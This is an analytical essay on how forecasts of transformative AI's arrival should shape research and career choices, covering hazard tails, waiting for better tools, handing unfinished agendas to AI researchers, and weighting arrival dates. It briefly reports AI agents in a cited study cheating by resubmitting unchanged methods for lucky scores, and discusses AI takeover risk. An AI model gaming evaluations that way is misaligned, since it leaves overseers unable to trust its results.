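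A thin tail is justified only if there is reason to think that the hazard will stay high or keep rising until the event happens. The most persuasive reason is the speed of the measured trends. METR, a research group that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In January 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and every 196 days over the full series since 2019. With exponential growth, even badly underestimating the required task length adds relatively little time to the forecast. If transformative AI requires tasks 1,000 times as long as someone had assumed, reaching that length takes about ten more doublings, or 2.4 years at the recent rate and 5.4 at the longer-run one.

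Demski also expects progress to continue past obstacles because, by his count, there have been two big changes of training method in four years, and he expects more. Language models trained only to imitate human writing could not be expected to go far beyond it. Companies then trained them on human judgements of their answers, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. Later they trained models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which raised the limit further. Benson-Tilsen's side can keep naming things that models can't do, but Demski replies that developers can keep trying to solve each one and don't have to remove every weakness. Once AI does enough of the research itself, it can help with the rest, which would raise the hazard just as growth in computing slows.

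This is a serious argument, and Amodei's forecast shows that someone running a leading AI company could hold a view this confident. But until the event arrives, the trend has to continue and the ability it measures has to be the one that matters. Nobody knows what length of task corresponds to AGI, or whether any length does. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure of the argument and expects a hazard of 2% a year if it is wrong. Even if the argument implied that the event would certainly come before year 15, the 20% doubt would leave a 9% chance of no event by year 40 and make the slow project worth 3.3 units. The forecaster would need to be much surer than 80% to dismiss the project. The trends are good evidence for putting a lot of probability on the next few years, but weaker evidence for putting almost none after 2040.

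### Checking a tail

Transformative AI will arrive at most once, so nobody can check a forecaster's 10% tail against a long record of similar cases. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance that it won't have arrived by year 25, whereas a constant hazard would give 1.3%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the outcome will favour his figure by nearly eight to one, but if it has, the outcome will favour the smaller figure by only about 1.1 to 1. Good evidence about the tail will therefore come only if AI hasn't arrived by year 25, which is too late to help anyone choose a project today.

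A good record on other subjects gives only limited support for the late end of a forecast. The astrophysicist Richard Gott predicted how long things would last from their present age alone, by assuming that he was observing them at a random moment in their existence. Ord reports that Gott tried this on 44 Broadway plays. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within his 95% intervals. But only 2.5% of plays, or about one of the 42, should outlast such an interval. The test could show that the intervals were not much too narrow, but it could provide almost no evidence about how long the longest-running plays would last.

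*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critique of Gott's rule, shows that the assumed death rate can affect the tail of a forecast much more than the middle. Gott's rule gives the journal *Nature* a 50% chance of continuing publication for more than 123 years after 1993 and a 10% chance of continuing for more than 1,107 years. The paper replaces the rule with a death rate that still falls with age but also takes account of a typical lifetime for journals. This lowers the first probability to about 30% and the second to 0.2%, about a fiftieth of Gott's figure.

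Ord warns that averages can be extremely sensitive to the tail when a distribution is very wide. Under the log-logistic forecast with shape 1, the average arrival date is infinite, and so is the value of a project that delivers one unit a year from year 15 until the event. Under a constant hazard with the same median, that project would be worth 5.1 units. Most of the infinite value would come from dates centuries away, about which nobody has any data, and something the forecaster hasn't thought of could easily make those dates irrelevant. A planner should therefore stop counting benefits at a date when the project itself would plausibly have ended, regardless of the AI forecast.

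For the slow project, that date is year 45. Moving one percentage point of probability from before year 15 to after year 45 adds 0.3 units to its value, so a disagreement of ten points changes the value by three units, which is most of the quick project's value. The slow project has the higher value if its survival probability averages more than roughly 12 to 16% between years 15 and 45. The exact threshold depends on the forecast for the first six years. The constant hazard gives an average of 15%, which is why those two projects were so close in value. A funder who can't defend a whole survival curve may still be able to judge whether 5% or 25% is a reasonable average for those thirty years.

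## What the project is worth if the event comes first

Suppose a company is eight years into developing a drug when transformative AI arrives. It still has its trial data, its trained staff and a record of which compounds failed. The formulas so far count only what a project delivers before the event, so they give this work no value. A second integral adds it:

V = ∫ b(t) S(t) dt + ∫ f(a) R(a) da

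Here f(a) is the probability density of the event arriving at date a, and R(a) is the residual value of the work done by that date. R(a) should include only benefits that come after the event and would not have occurred without the project.

If AI would eventually produce the same thing anyway, the residual value is a kind of speed-up value. The slow project in the earlier examples needs 15 years of development and then yields one unit a year for 30 years. Suppose AI would need five years after its arrival to develop the same product from nothing, but only two if it could start from a finished human design. The design would then be worth three extra years of benefits, or 3 units. If the event interrupts development, let the unfinished design be worth a proportionate share, so that R(a) = 3 × a/15. For simplicity, an event that comes after year 15 leaves no residual value. With a constant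 hazard, the results are:

| Median arrival date | Value delivered before the event | Residual value | Residual value as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| 10 years | 4.5 | 0.8 | 15% |
| 20 years | 11.1 | 0.6 | 5% |

An earlier event is more likely to interrupt development, but it also leaves less work to pass on, so the residual value changes little from row to row, even though its share of the total changes a great deal. For someone whose median forecast is five years, half of the slow project's value comes from work that the event interrupts.

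The event's effect on a piece of work is uncertain, so R(a) is an average over several outcomes. The event may destroy the work or the people who could use it, something better may replace it, or AI may take it over and finish it.

### Work that the event destroys

The residual value is zero if nobody is left to use the work. In a comment on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 forum post by Vladimir Nesov, the user Haiku writes that an early arrival very likely means "we're just dead". But someone who gives that outcome a 25% chance should reduce the slow project's 3 units only to 2.25.

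Some unfinished work, such as a campaign for a law that has to take effect before the event, becomes worthless even if the world comes through it well.

The assumption of a total loss is a poor one for unfinished projects that record slow processes. Another commenter on Nesov's post, avturchin, discusses research on ageing, which many people call irrelevant because they expect AI to solve the problem. Most of that research collects data on processes that take decades, and longer series of measurements would make the problem easier for AI. An AI that arrives in 2035 can't collect blood samples that nobody took in 2026. A study that follows the same people for 30 years may therefore keep much of its value if the event comes in year 12, even though it has published none of its main results.

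### The wait calculation

Better technology can overtake a project without destroying anything. A spacecraft may take thousands of years to reach another star, and one that leaves later with a better engine could get there first. *Interstellar Travel* (Kennedy, 2006) describes how this could stop anyone from leaving, because travellers would always expect a faster ship to pass them. But Kennedy also found a best time to leave, and anyone who leaves before or after it arrives later.

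The calculation works for any task that gets quicker as tools improve. Suppose a task would take D years with today's tools, and the time it needs falls at a continuous rate g. Someone who waits w years before starting will need D × e^(−gw) years for the work, and will finish at

T(w) = w + D × e^(−gw)

Waiting another year costs a year and shortens the work. At first the saving may be larger than the cost, but it shrinks as the task gets shorter. The best time to start is when the two are equal, which is where the derivative 1 − gD × e^(−gw) is zero. Solving for w gives

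w = ln(gD) / g

At the best starting time, the task takes 1/g years, no matter how long it would have taken at the beginning. If gD is 1 or less, the task already takes 1/g years or less, so the best time to start is now.

For example, if a task takes ten years and tools halve the time needed every two years, then g is ln 2 / 2, or 0.347, and gD is 3.47.

| Start in year | Time the task then takes | Finished in year |
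|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 years | 10.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 years | 7.0 |
| 3.6 | 2.9 years | 6.5 |
| 5 | 1.8 years | 6.8 |
| 8 | 0.6 years | 8.6 |

The exact start date matters little, since anyone who starts between year 2 and year 5.5 finishes by year 7.

Kennedy's example is a trip to Barnard's Star, six light-years away. Centauri Dreams, a site about interstellar flight, quotes a journey time of 12,000 years at about 150 kilometres per second, and an achievable speed that doubles every century. With these figures, the formula gives a wait of about 640 years and a journey of 144 years, close to Kennedy's 635 and 145, which Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes.

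The answer depends heavily on the rate of improvement. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, measured how top speeds grew from a steam locomotive of 1804 to the Voyager 1 probe, and found a doubling every 15 years instead of every 100. At that rate, the wait for the same trip is about 137 years and the journey takes 22. If the growth continues, which Heller does not claim, waiting never leads to an earlier arrival at a star that a ship could already reach in less than about 22 years.

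The case for waiting also depends on the trend lasting until the work starts. *Simulations* (2012), which applies the formula to scientific computing, warns that extrapolating the growth of computing power will fail at some point. If the tools in the ten-year example stopped improving after one year, the task would never take less than 7.1 years. Someone who had waited until year 3.6 to start would finish in year 10.7, later than someone who had started at once with the old tools.

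A reader of Centauri Dreams ran a calculation for a year on a $100,000 machine in 1982 and could later have repeated it in under two hours on a $400 home computer, but he learned a lot by writing the program. He also pointed out that if everyone waited for faster computers, nobody would buy the present ones, and the sales that fund progress would collapse. Similarly, a specialised method that only one laboratory is developing won't improve if that laboratory waits, whereas AI coding tools will improve whatever a particular researcher does.

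### Changing tools along the way

A spacecraft can't change its engine halfway. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a light-hearted 1999 paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, similarly assumes that a researcher buys a computer once and keeps it until the calculation is finished. Computing power at a given price was then doubling every 18 months. At that rate, a calculation that would take less than 26 months on a computer bought now should start immediately. One that would take 41 months should start after a year's wait, and will still finish three months sooner than if it had started at once.

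The result changes if the researcher can replace the computer during the calculation. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* applied the same reasoning to developers who train large AI models while hardware and methods improve. It concluded that the best training run lasts less than 3 months if developers can't upgrade their hardware during the run, and less than 1.2 years if they can.

For most research, changing tools is much easier than changing an engine in space. If someone starts the ten-year task today and adopts every better tool as it appears, the speed of the work grows at rate g and the task is finished after

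ln(1 + gD) / g = 4.3 years

This is two years sooner than the best result with a single set of tools. If the event's median date is ten years away, the project has a 74% chance of finishing before it. That chance is 64% for someone who waits 3.6 years and then keeps the same tools, and 50% for someone who starts now and never changes them. These percentages again assume that the speed of the tools and the date of the event are independent, although faster tools probably mean an earlier event.

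A single breakthrough is also different from a steady trend. In Heller's example, if the Breakthrough Starshot project succeeds, it will send tiny sails to the stars at a fifth of the speed of light starting around 2040, about 150 years ahead of the historical trend. The wait formula can't account for a jump like that because its date is unknown, so a planner has to use a forecast of the date instead.

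*Investment Timing and Technological Breakthroughs* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2021) models a firm that can invest in today's technology or wait for a better one that may arrive at any time. Like the formula at the start of this section, the firm's expected payoff has two parts: what it gets if it invests before the breakthrough and what it gets if the breakthrough comes first. The firm always requires a higher return from today's technology than it would if no better one could appear. A higher required return seems right for a factory, which ties up capital for decades, but it matters less for a research team that can adopt the new technology when it comes or abandon the project.

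### Postponing engineering-heavy research

In 2025, AI safety researchers began to apply the wait calculation to their own work. One version of the advice was to assume that the time needed to write research code would halve each year. Under that assumption, a large technical project would take a quarter of the engineering time in two years, so researchers were advised to explain in writing why it had to happen now before starting it. In the comments on Nesov's post, Nikola Jurkovic also recommends delaying engineering-heavy projects until engineering takes little effort compared with other work.

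If coding time halves every year, 1/g is 1.44 years, or about 17 months. A project that needs less coding than that will finish soonest if it starts now. Few research papers need more, so the wait calculation doesn't support postponing them if the aim is an early result.

The better argument for postponing is that it saves labour. If a paper needs six months of coding now, it will need three after a year's wait. The result comes in month 15 instead of month 6, but the researcher has three extra months for other work. The saving is larger for the ten-year task. Someone who starts after 3.6 years and keeps adopting better tools needs 2 years of work instead of 4.3, but finishes 1.3 years later than someone who started at once. Postponing makes sense if the researcher has other useful work that won't get easier, but not if other people are waiting for the result.

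Those saved months may also become harder to spare. *The unintended consequences of large language models* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) models a researcher who first finds out how promising a project is and then decides how thoroughly to develop it. If AI speeds up the search for promising projects or chores such as formatting and figures, the researcher's time becomes more valuable, because there is always another project to begin. Researchers then develop each project less thoroughly. Only tools that speed up the deeper development have the opposite effect. The model is theoretical and uses no data, but it suggests that anyone who puts off a difficult project risks having many quick projects compete for the same months later.

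Better tools don't shorten every part of a project. A trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years, and researchers can't run a series of experiments all at once if each result determines the next experiment. Training people also takes time. Recognised credentials and good contacts take years to acquire, and Jurkovic warns that AI companies may hire only researchers who have one or the other to supervise their AI agents.

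Suppose that four years of the ten-year task are trials of this kind and six are engineering that gets twice as fast every two years. If the team postpones the whole project, the earliest it can finish is year 9.0, by starting in year 2.1. If it can run the trials first, it can start them today, begin the engineering in year 4, when the six years of work take only 1.5, and finish in year 5.5. The team should therefore start the trials now and leave the engineering until later, unless it has to build the equipment before it can run the trials.

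### Handing unfinished work to AI researchers

Nesov argues that even research with no hope of becoming useful for decades can be worth doing just before AI takes over most research. His main example is agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. When AI can do research, people will have to tell it what to work on. A written research agenda, however incomplete, lets them direct the AI to a particular problem, where they would otherwise have to rely more on its own judgement about which problems matter.

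This argument applies even if the event comes early. It concerns R(a) for early values of a, so it still holds for someone who thinks the first integral is close to zero. Nesov thinks the argument matters less for research on how language models work inside, or on safeguards that keep untrustworthy AI under control, because that research may be useful soon anyway.

Jurkovic replies that somebody has to decide to have the AI pursue the agenda. If the leaders of an AI company don't take a line of research seriously, their AI workforce is unlikely to work on it, and the human effort will probably have been wasted. He concludes that researchers should put much more effort into making their ideas credible. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth disagrees. No company is far ahead of the others, so he expects at least one of them to keep selling access to nearly the best models. Researchers outside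 the companies could then direct the AI themselves, and would mainly need to know how to use it well.

Other commenters doubt that this access will be enough. Lucas Teixeira points out that the companies own most of the computing power and may use it to speed up their own research. Outsiders might then make quick progress and still fall behind. Thane Ruthenis adds that the companies could stop selling their most capable models. If progress accelerated, a 90-day delay in getting a new model could leave outsiders with a far weaker one. Whether access is enough may well depend on the field. A few people with ordinary access could continue a mathematical agenda, but an agenda that requires training large models would need a company's support.

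The people who direct the AI must also be able to judge its results. One commenter says the most important things to have ready are a way to verify an approach and evidence about whether it can work. Judging results is hard in agent foundations, where researchers agree on few tests of success. Another commenter objects that the plan assumes an AI that can do the research but will still follow instructions.

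Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, accepts that half-finished research is probably worth something to a future AI, but estimates, without giving a calculation, that short timelines make it about a tenth as useful. The slow project's finished design is worth the same fraction, 3 units out of 30. A planner could reach a tenth by assuming a 50% chance that someone pursues the agenda, a 50% chance that they can tell good results from bad ones, and 40% of the full value if both happen.

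He also worries that a mistaken agenda could mislead the AI that inherits it, which would make R(a) negative. He suspects some motivated reasoning too, since people who work on long-term theory want reasons to continue. These are good grounds for a low estimate of R(a), but even a value of one tenth doubles the value of the slow project for someone with a five-year median.

The residual value also depends on how quickly it builds up. The table at the start of this section is based on the assumption that it grows in proportion to the time spent. If the first few months produced a clear statement of the problem that was already worth the full 3 units, the residual value with a ten-year median would be 1.9 units instead of 0.8. A theorist who expects AI soon should therefore write down the question, the failed approaches and the standard for a good answer early, instead of saving them for a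 final book.

### What AI researchers can do with a human agenda

The closest test of the handover argument comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study partly from the AI company Anthropic. They asked AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery of the user, all of which already have benchmarks. Teams of five agents worked for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, inventing training methods, trying each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor and sharing the results. Their best methods reduced all ten problems, and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on larger models.

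The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems these people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because each person had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

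In another experiment, 30 teams of agents each started from one of the human ideas and 30 chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that passing on a short proposal may add little when the problem already has a benchmark.

The experiment is weaker evidence about an agenda that took years to develop. Both groups had read the same survey of published research, so the experiment tested only whether a person should choose the starting point. The published work seems to have mattered a good deal. Without the literature review, the agents' score on one problem fell from 29.4% to 20.7% of the possible improvement, though each condition had only one run. On flattery, 98% of the agents' methods built on the same approach from a 2023 paper. Human research therefore shaped the agents' work through the literature rather than through individual instructions. People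 had also created the benchmarks the agents used to measure their success.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens without such a benchmark. They gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use to answer the central question of each of two unpublished papers. The people who had written those papers then reviewed the agent's papers as if for a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1.

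The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The 2025 advice was right to expect that engineering would come to require little human effort. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reaches the same conclusion about the engineering side of AI development in *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in the newsletter Import AI. He writes that models may also become able to come up with creative ideas for new lines of research if present trends continue.

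The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed mainly in judgement. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The agents asked other AI systems for reviews, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing the research. Both stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

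Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the results and had already answered the same questions in their own way. But a second system from another company made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the papers. Both studies used the same main model, Claude Opus 4.8. It did well when a benchmark scored every attempt within the hour and badly when it had to decide for itself whether an idea deserved more work, most likely because of the difference in feedback.

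If so, a research agenda keeps more of its value when it also includes a way to recognise success. Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents in their experiment no such guidance, and deliberately gave no hints about promising directions. The agents could have learned from a mature agenda that a small test proves little, or which failures to expect before an approach works. This is a reasonable hope, but neither study tested it.

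Mathematics may be the best case, because anyone can check a proof. The AI system that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture had a precise question to answer, and a theorist who turns vague ideas into precise conjectures prepares such questions. David Africa, one of the human authors who reviewed the agents' papers, tentatively estimated that the automation of well-defined theoretical work may lag behind that of experimental AI research by 6 to 12 months. That delay is short for a project that would take people decades, but during those months AI could already be speeding up the development of more dangerous systems.

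Cheating makes good tests even more important. Chen and colleagues found it in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, usually when an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score. They could recognise this because they had fixed the rules and measurements in advance. They also expect harder alignment failures to appear only during tasks that last for days. AI agents studying those failures would need many long runs, and would have to wait for the results much as human researchers do.

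A human research agenda will probably lose value as AI gets better at choosing and judging research. Suppose the event is the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such a system could write a better agenda itself, perhaps within days, and unfinished code would be worth very little. People would still need some way to decide whether to trust the AI, and some decisions that depend on that trust may come after the event. Tests they already understand would help them then, and so would long records of slow processes, which the AI couldn't recreate.

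This also limits what a team loses by postponing its engineering. With a ten-year median, the event has a 22% chance of coming during the 3.6-year wait in the ten-year example. A team that has done nothing by then has nothing to hand over, but if it has spent those years running the trials and working out how to judge an answer, the missing engineering is the part that AI could most easily supply.

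## Counting some arrival dates more than others

The calculations so far treat work that is ready before the event as equally useful whether AI arrives in 2028 or in 2045. But its leverage may differ between those dates, because an early arrival finds fewer people prepared and a late one leaves more time to build up resources. To include this, write L(a) for the leverage if the event arrives at date a, and B(a) for everything the project delivers before that date. The value is then

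V = ∫ f(a) L(a) B(a) da

Dividing f(a) × L(a) by its total over all dates gives weights that add up to 1, which a planner can use in place of the forecast. These weights are not beliefs about when the event will come. Someone who expects AI around 2035 may reasonably plan as if it were coming around 2030, because their work would achieve more if AI came early.

If the hazard is constant with a ten-year median, and leverage halves with every ten years the event takes to arrive, the weights are the same as for a constant hazard with a five-year median. If leverage instead doubles every 20 years, the weights match those for a 20-year median. The quick project from the earlier examples is worth more than three times as much as the slow one in the first case, and less than half as much in the second. Two people who agree about when AI will arrive can therefore disagree about which project to fund.

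### A master's degree in public policy

tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, uses a career decision to show how much the choice of weights can matter. The author, Trevor Levin, imagines someone who could take a policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree. The degree would make them 40% more effective in each year of work after it, until the end of 2036. From then on, the rest of their record would matter more and the degree would make no difference.

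Suppose the median date for transformative AI is the end of 2033. Someone who skips the degree works for seven years before then, while someone who takes it works for five years at 1.4 times the effect, which is equivalent to seven years without the degree. If we treat the median as a deadline, the two choices are equally valuable.

Levin then spreads the arrival date over periods that roughly match presidential terms and finds that the degree "barely wins". The degree takes up two years that could be spent working and adds 40% to the value of the next eight years' work, so it is worthwhile if work in those eight years is worth more than 2.5 times as much as work in the first two. With a constant hazard and a median at the end of 2033, it is worth 2.498 times as much, which is still practically a tie. If the median is a year later, the degree wins by about 2%. On Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast,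 it loses by about 5%. It is right to use a distribution here, but doing so doesn't clearly show whether to get the degree.

Levin then asks when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI's effect on the future. He thinks they have probably made some already. Others will come shortly before or after AI becomes able to threaten human survival. If humanity avoids that danger, people will still have to decide how to use what AI can do. This approach no longer treats AI's arrival as the end of the payoff, so it replaces the survival probability with the importance of the decisions in each period.

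Levin relies on Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, for the figures. Greenblatt forecasts a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031. In a conversation with Levin, he endorsed assigning roughly 15% of decision importance to the years before 2029, 25% to 2029–2032, 20% to 2033–2036 and 40% to later years. If importance is spread evenly within each period, half of it comes after the end of 2034, more than three years after his median date for full automation.

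Levin then multiplies each share by the leverage of work in that period. He uses a leverage of 3 for the years before 2029, 1 for 2029–2036 and 1/3 for later years. The products are 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives his final weights.

| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 | Value of work to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision importance | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% | |
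| Work without the degree | 15 | 25 | 20 | | 60 |
| Work with the degree | 0 | 35 | 28 | | 63 |
| Importance adjusted for leverage | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% | |
| Work without the degree | 44 | 24 | 19 | | 87 |
| Work with the degree | 0 | 34 | 27 | | 61 |

The table leaves out work after 2036 because the degree doesn't affect it. Weighted by decision importance, the degree comes out 5% ahead. After adjusting for leverage, it comes out 30% behind, and it would have to double the person's yearly effect to break even.

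The two choices are equally valuable when the leverage multiplier for the years before 2029 is 1.2. At that value, the two years of work lost to the degree are worth 15 × 1.2 = 18, and the extra 40% on later work is worth 0.4 × 45 = 18. The multiplier of 1/3 does not affect the comparison. Anyone who accepts the rest of the example therefore only has to decide whether work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years.

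Levin is on a four-year leave from his master's degree and probably won't go back, but he doesn't conclude that nobody should take one.

The multiplication also mixes decision dates with arrival dates. The importance shares depend on when people make decisions, but the multiplier of 3 applies to worlds where AI arrives before 2029. Some important decisions before 2029 will be about AI that arrives much later. If 5 of the 15 points belong to such decisions and get a multiplier of 1, the weight before 2029 falls from 45 to 35. The degree then loses by 21% instead of 30%.

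### When early work serves later decisions

In Levin's sum, work counts only towards decisions in the period when the person does it. This is reasonable for an official advising on this year's bill, but it doesn't fit research as well, because a result from 2028 can still inform a decision in 2035. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) instead treats safety research as a stock that spending adds to.

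Suppose each year of work adds the same amount to such a stock and nothing in it goes out of date. A year's work then serves every decision in later periods and, on average, half of those in its own period. A year of work in 2027–2028 is therefore worth 7.5 + 25 + 20 + 40 = 92.5 points of decision importance. The next table gives the results for all ten years.

| | Decision importance only | Adjusted for leverage |
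|---|---|---|
| One year of work in 2027–2028 | 92.5 | 80.8 |
| One year of work in 2029–2032 | 72.5 | 45.8 |
| One year of work in 2033–2036 | 50.0 | 23.3 |
| Ten years without the degree | 675 | 438 |
| Eight years with the degree | 686 | 387 |
| Effect of taking the degree | +2% | −12% |

Accumulation narrows the gap between the two choices in both columns. The degree's 5% advantage shrinks to 2% because early research now also counts toward later decisions. Its 30% disadvantage shrinks to 12% because the early research is no longer the only work that benefits from being early, and much of the person's work in 2029–2036 still serves important decisions.

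The multiplier for decisions after 2036 now matters too. If those decisions keep their full weight, the degree breaks even when the multiplier before 2029 is about 1.7. If they count for only a third, the degree loses even if the multiplier before 2029 is zero. A researcher who uses Levin's method should therefore think about the late multiplier as carefully as the early one.

Most research is somewhere between these two cases. A study of how one model behaves may be out of date within a year, while a proof may last for good. If a researcher's results lose half their value every few years, the right answer is between those in the two tables.

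### Ord and Cotton-Barratt on timing

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked whether an hour of work does more good now or later. His main reason for waiting was nearsightedness, meaning that people who prepare for a distant danger can't yet see which part of it will matter. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that it was the wrong one, that others would have done the work anyway, or that later tools would have made it easy.

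Other kinds of work do more good when done early. Correcting a movement's direction helps more before it has gone far the wrong way. Improving one's own skills, such as by getting a university degree (Ord's example), helps more when there are more years left to use them. Growing the movement can have the largest effect, and Ord thinks an early hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. He is least sure about research that requires a long series of steps, which may need to start early because the steps can't be done in parallel, even with more people.

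Ord thought it plausible that nearsightedness made specific research in 2014 worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. He recommended about a decade of building up the field, followed by more direct research. He cited a survey in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI in 2040, so he thought there were 25 to 35 years left before most of the risk. That decade is now over and many forecasts have moved earlier, so his argument supports direct work much more than it did then.

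Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned one of these considerations into a formula for leverage. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, the amount of work needed to solve it might be anything across several orders of magnitude. He therefore assumes that each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of success. If r(a) is the total work that people will have done by the time the event arrives at date a, one more unit adds a chance proportional to 1/r(a):

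L(a) ∝ 1 / r(a)

A year of research added to a total of 1,000 years is worth ten times as much as one added to 10,000. An added year therefore makes more difference if the arrival date is early, because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem.

Cotton-Barratt multiplied three ratios to compare preparing for AI that arrives within 20 years with preparing for AI that arrives in the following five decades. He asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates and used the medians.

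| Ratio | Median | Range of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI in the early period, relative to the later one | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work to early AI, relative to later AI | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work by the time it matters, later relative to early | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |

The product is 3.3, so extra work on early AI came out about three times as valuable even though early AI seemed much less likely.

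This calculation assumes that today's work has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes instead that raising the total work on a problem by 1% now keeps the total 1% higher from then on. Under his assumption about doublings, the extra 1% adds the same chance of success whenever the event comes, so leverage no longer falls with time. In this model, work on later AI was about 1.5 times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

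The leverage curve therefore depends on the project as well as the event. A technical paper that only a few specialists will read probably has leverage close to 1/r(a). A training programme whose graduates go on to train others may have nearly flat leverage. A planner who uses one set of multipliers for both will undervalue the training programme.

Recent growth in the field suggests roughly how quickly leverage could fall. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted 500 full-time staff in non-technical AI safety, which includes policy and advocacy, and estimated growth of about 30% a year. If the total work grows at that rate, leverage under Cotton-Barratt's first model falls to a third in just over four years. This roughly matches Levin's multiplier of 3, provided the growth continues and the work doesn't itself bring in more people.

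### The case for weighting early dates

In a comment on *Broad Timelines*, Ord's essay for Forethought, Greenblatt accepts that forecasts should be broad but thinks most people should still focus on the early part. He gives AI a 25% chance of fully automating its own research within 2.5 years and a 50% chance within five, so he considers early dates likely as well as important.

Another of his reasons, besides neglect, is that AI is easier to prepare for if it arrives while little has changed. Anyone preparing for 2028 can be fairly sure which companies, governments and technical methods will matter. For 2035, Ord's essay describes possible changes in all of these, including new leading companies after a financial crash and a Chinese chip industry that has overtaken its rivals. Nine years before Ord wrote, there were no large language models. Greenblatt adds that people think more clearly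 about a danger they can picture in detail.

Levin uses this point to distinguish a degree from research. A degree is useful in many possible futures, while research aimed at a late arrival depends on guesses about what AI development will look like, so it is less concrete as well as less neglected.

Greenblatt also thinks that work planned for an early arrival of AI remains useful if AI comes late, while work planned for a late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. This seems right for people who learn to test models or write safety rules. But a company that believes AI is close can decide to race to build it first and try to make it safe, which would do harm if there was more time.

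His remaining argument is that AI is more dangerous if it comes early and that most kinds of work achieve more in a more dangerous world. He admits that this depends on his view of the risk. Another commenter on the essay observes that people are also less likely to solve alignment if they have less time, which makes working on it less attractive.

A simple model shows when each of them is right. Suppose the chance of a good outcome, p, rises along an S-shaped logistic curve as people do more work. A little extra work raises p by an amount proportional to p × (1 − p), which is greatest when p is 50%. If p is 50% for an early arrival and 90% for a late one, extra work raises p 2.8 times as much in the early case. If p is 5% early and 50% late, it raises p more than five times as much in the late case. Someone who thinks an early arrival would almost certainly end in disaster should therefore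 put more weight on late dates, unless they have a plan that could greatly improve the odds.

### What is left to save

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) accepts much of the argument from neglect but adds something that it leaves out. Preventing an AI takeover is only as valuable as the future that follows. The value of work against takeover is therefore

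Reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if AI does not take over

Two researchers, Mia and Will, estimated how the second factor changes with the arrival date of AI that fully automates AI research. They assumed that almost all of the future's value depends on getting close to the best possible outcome. They then listed four things that would have to go well and estimated the chance of each, given that AI doesn't take over and that the earlier items on the list have gone well.

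| What has to go well (estimates by Mia / Will) | By end of 2027 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly all resources | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great war | 97% / 99% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 96% |
| People with good enough values hold power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 20% | 55% / 14% |
| They reflect well and can reach agreements | 50% / 35% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
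| All four | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

On these figures, the future is worth roughly 30% to 50% more if AI automates its own research by 2035 than if it does so by 2027, when the main concern is that rapid progress could let a few people seize control. Forethought estimates that the future is worth 55% to 90% more for 2035 than for 2045, mainly because China is more likely to lead by 2045 and both researchers think extreme concentration of power is more likely under Chinese control. Mia's published total for 2045 is 0.14, but her four estimates multiply to 0.16, which would lower the top of that range to about 75%.

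Mia and Will differ by a factor of nearly five on the value of the future for 2027, but they nearly agree on how that value compares with the value for 2035. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent estimates, since they work together and Will credits Mia with one of his arguments. They also write that using a slightly different model, or repeating the exercise on another day, could easily have made the early future the most valuable.

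If Levin's multiplier of 3 covers only how much risk the work would remove, dividing it by Forethought's 1.3 or 1.5 corrects it to about 2.3 or 2, still well above the break-even value of 1.2. The degree would be the better choice only if the later future were worth more than 2.5 times as much as the early one, and neither researcher's estimates are close to that.

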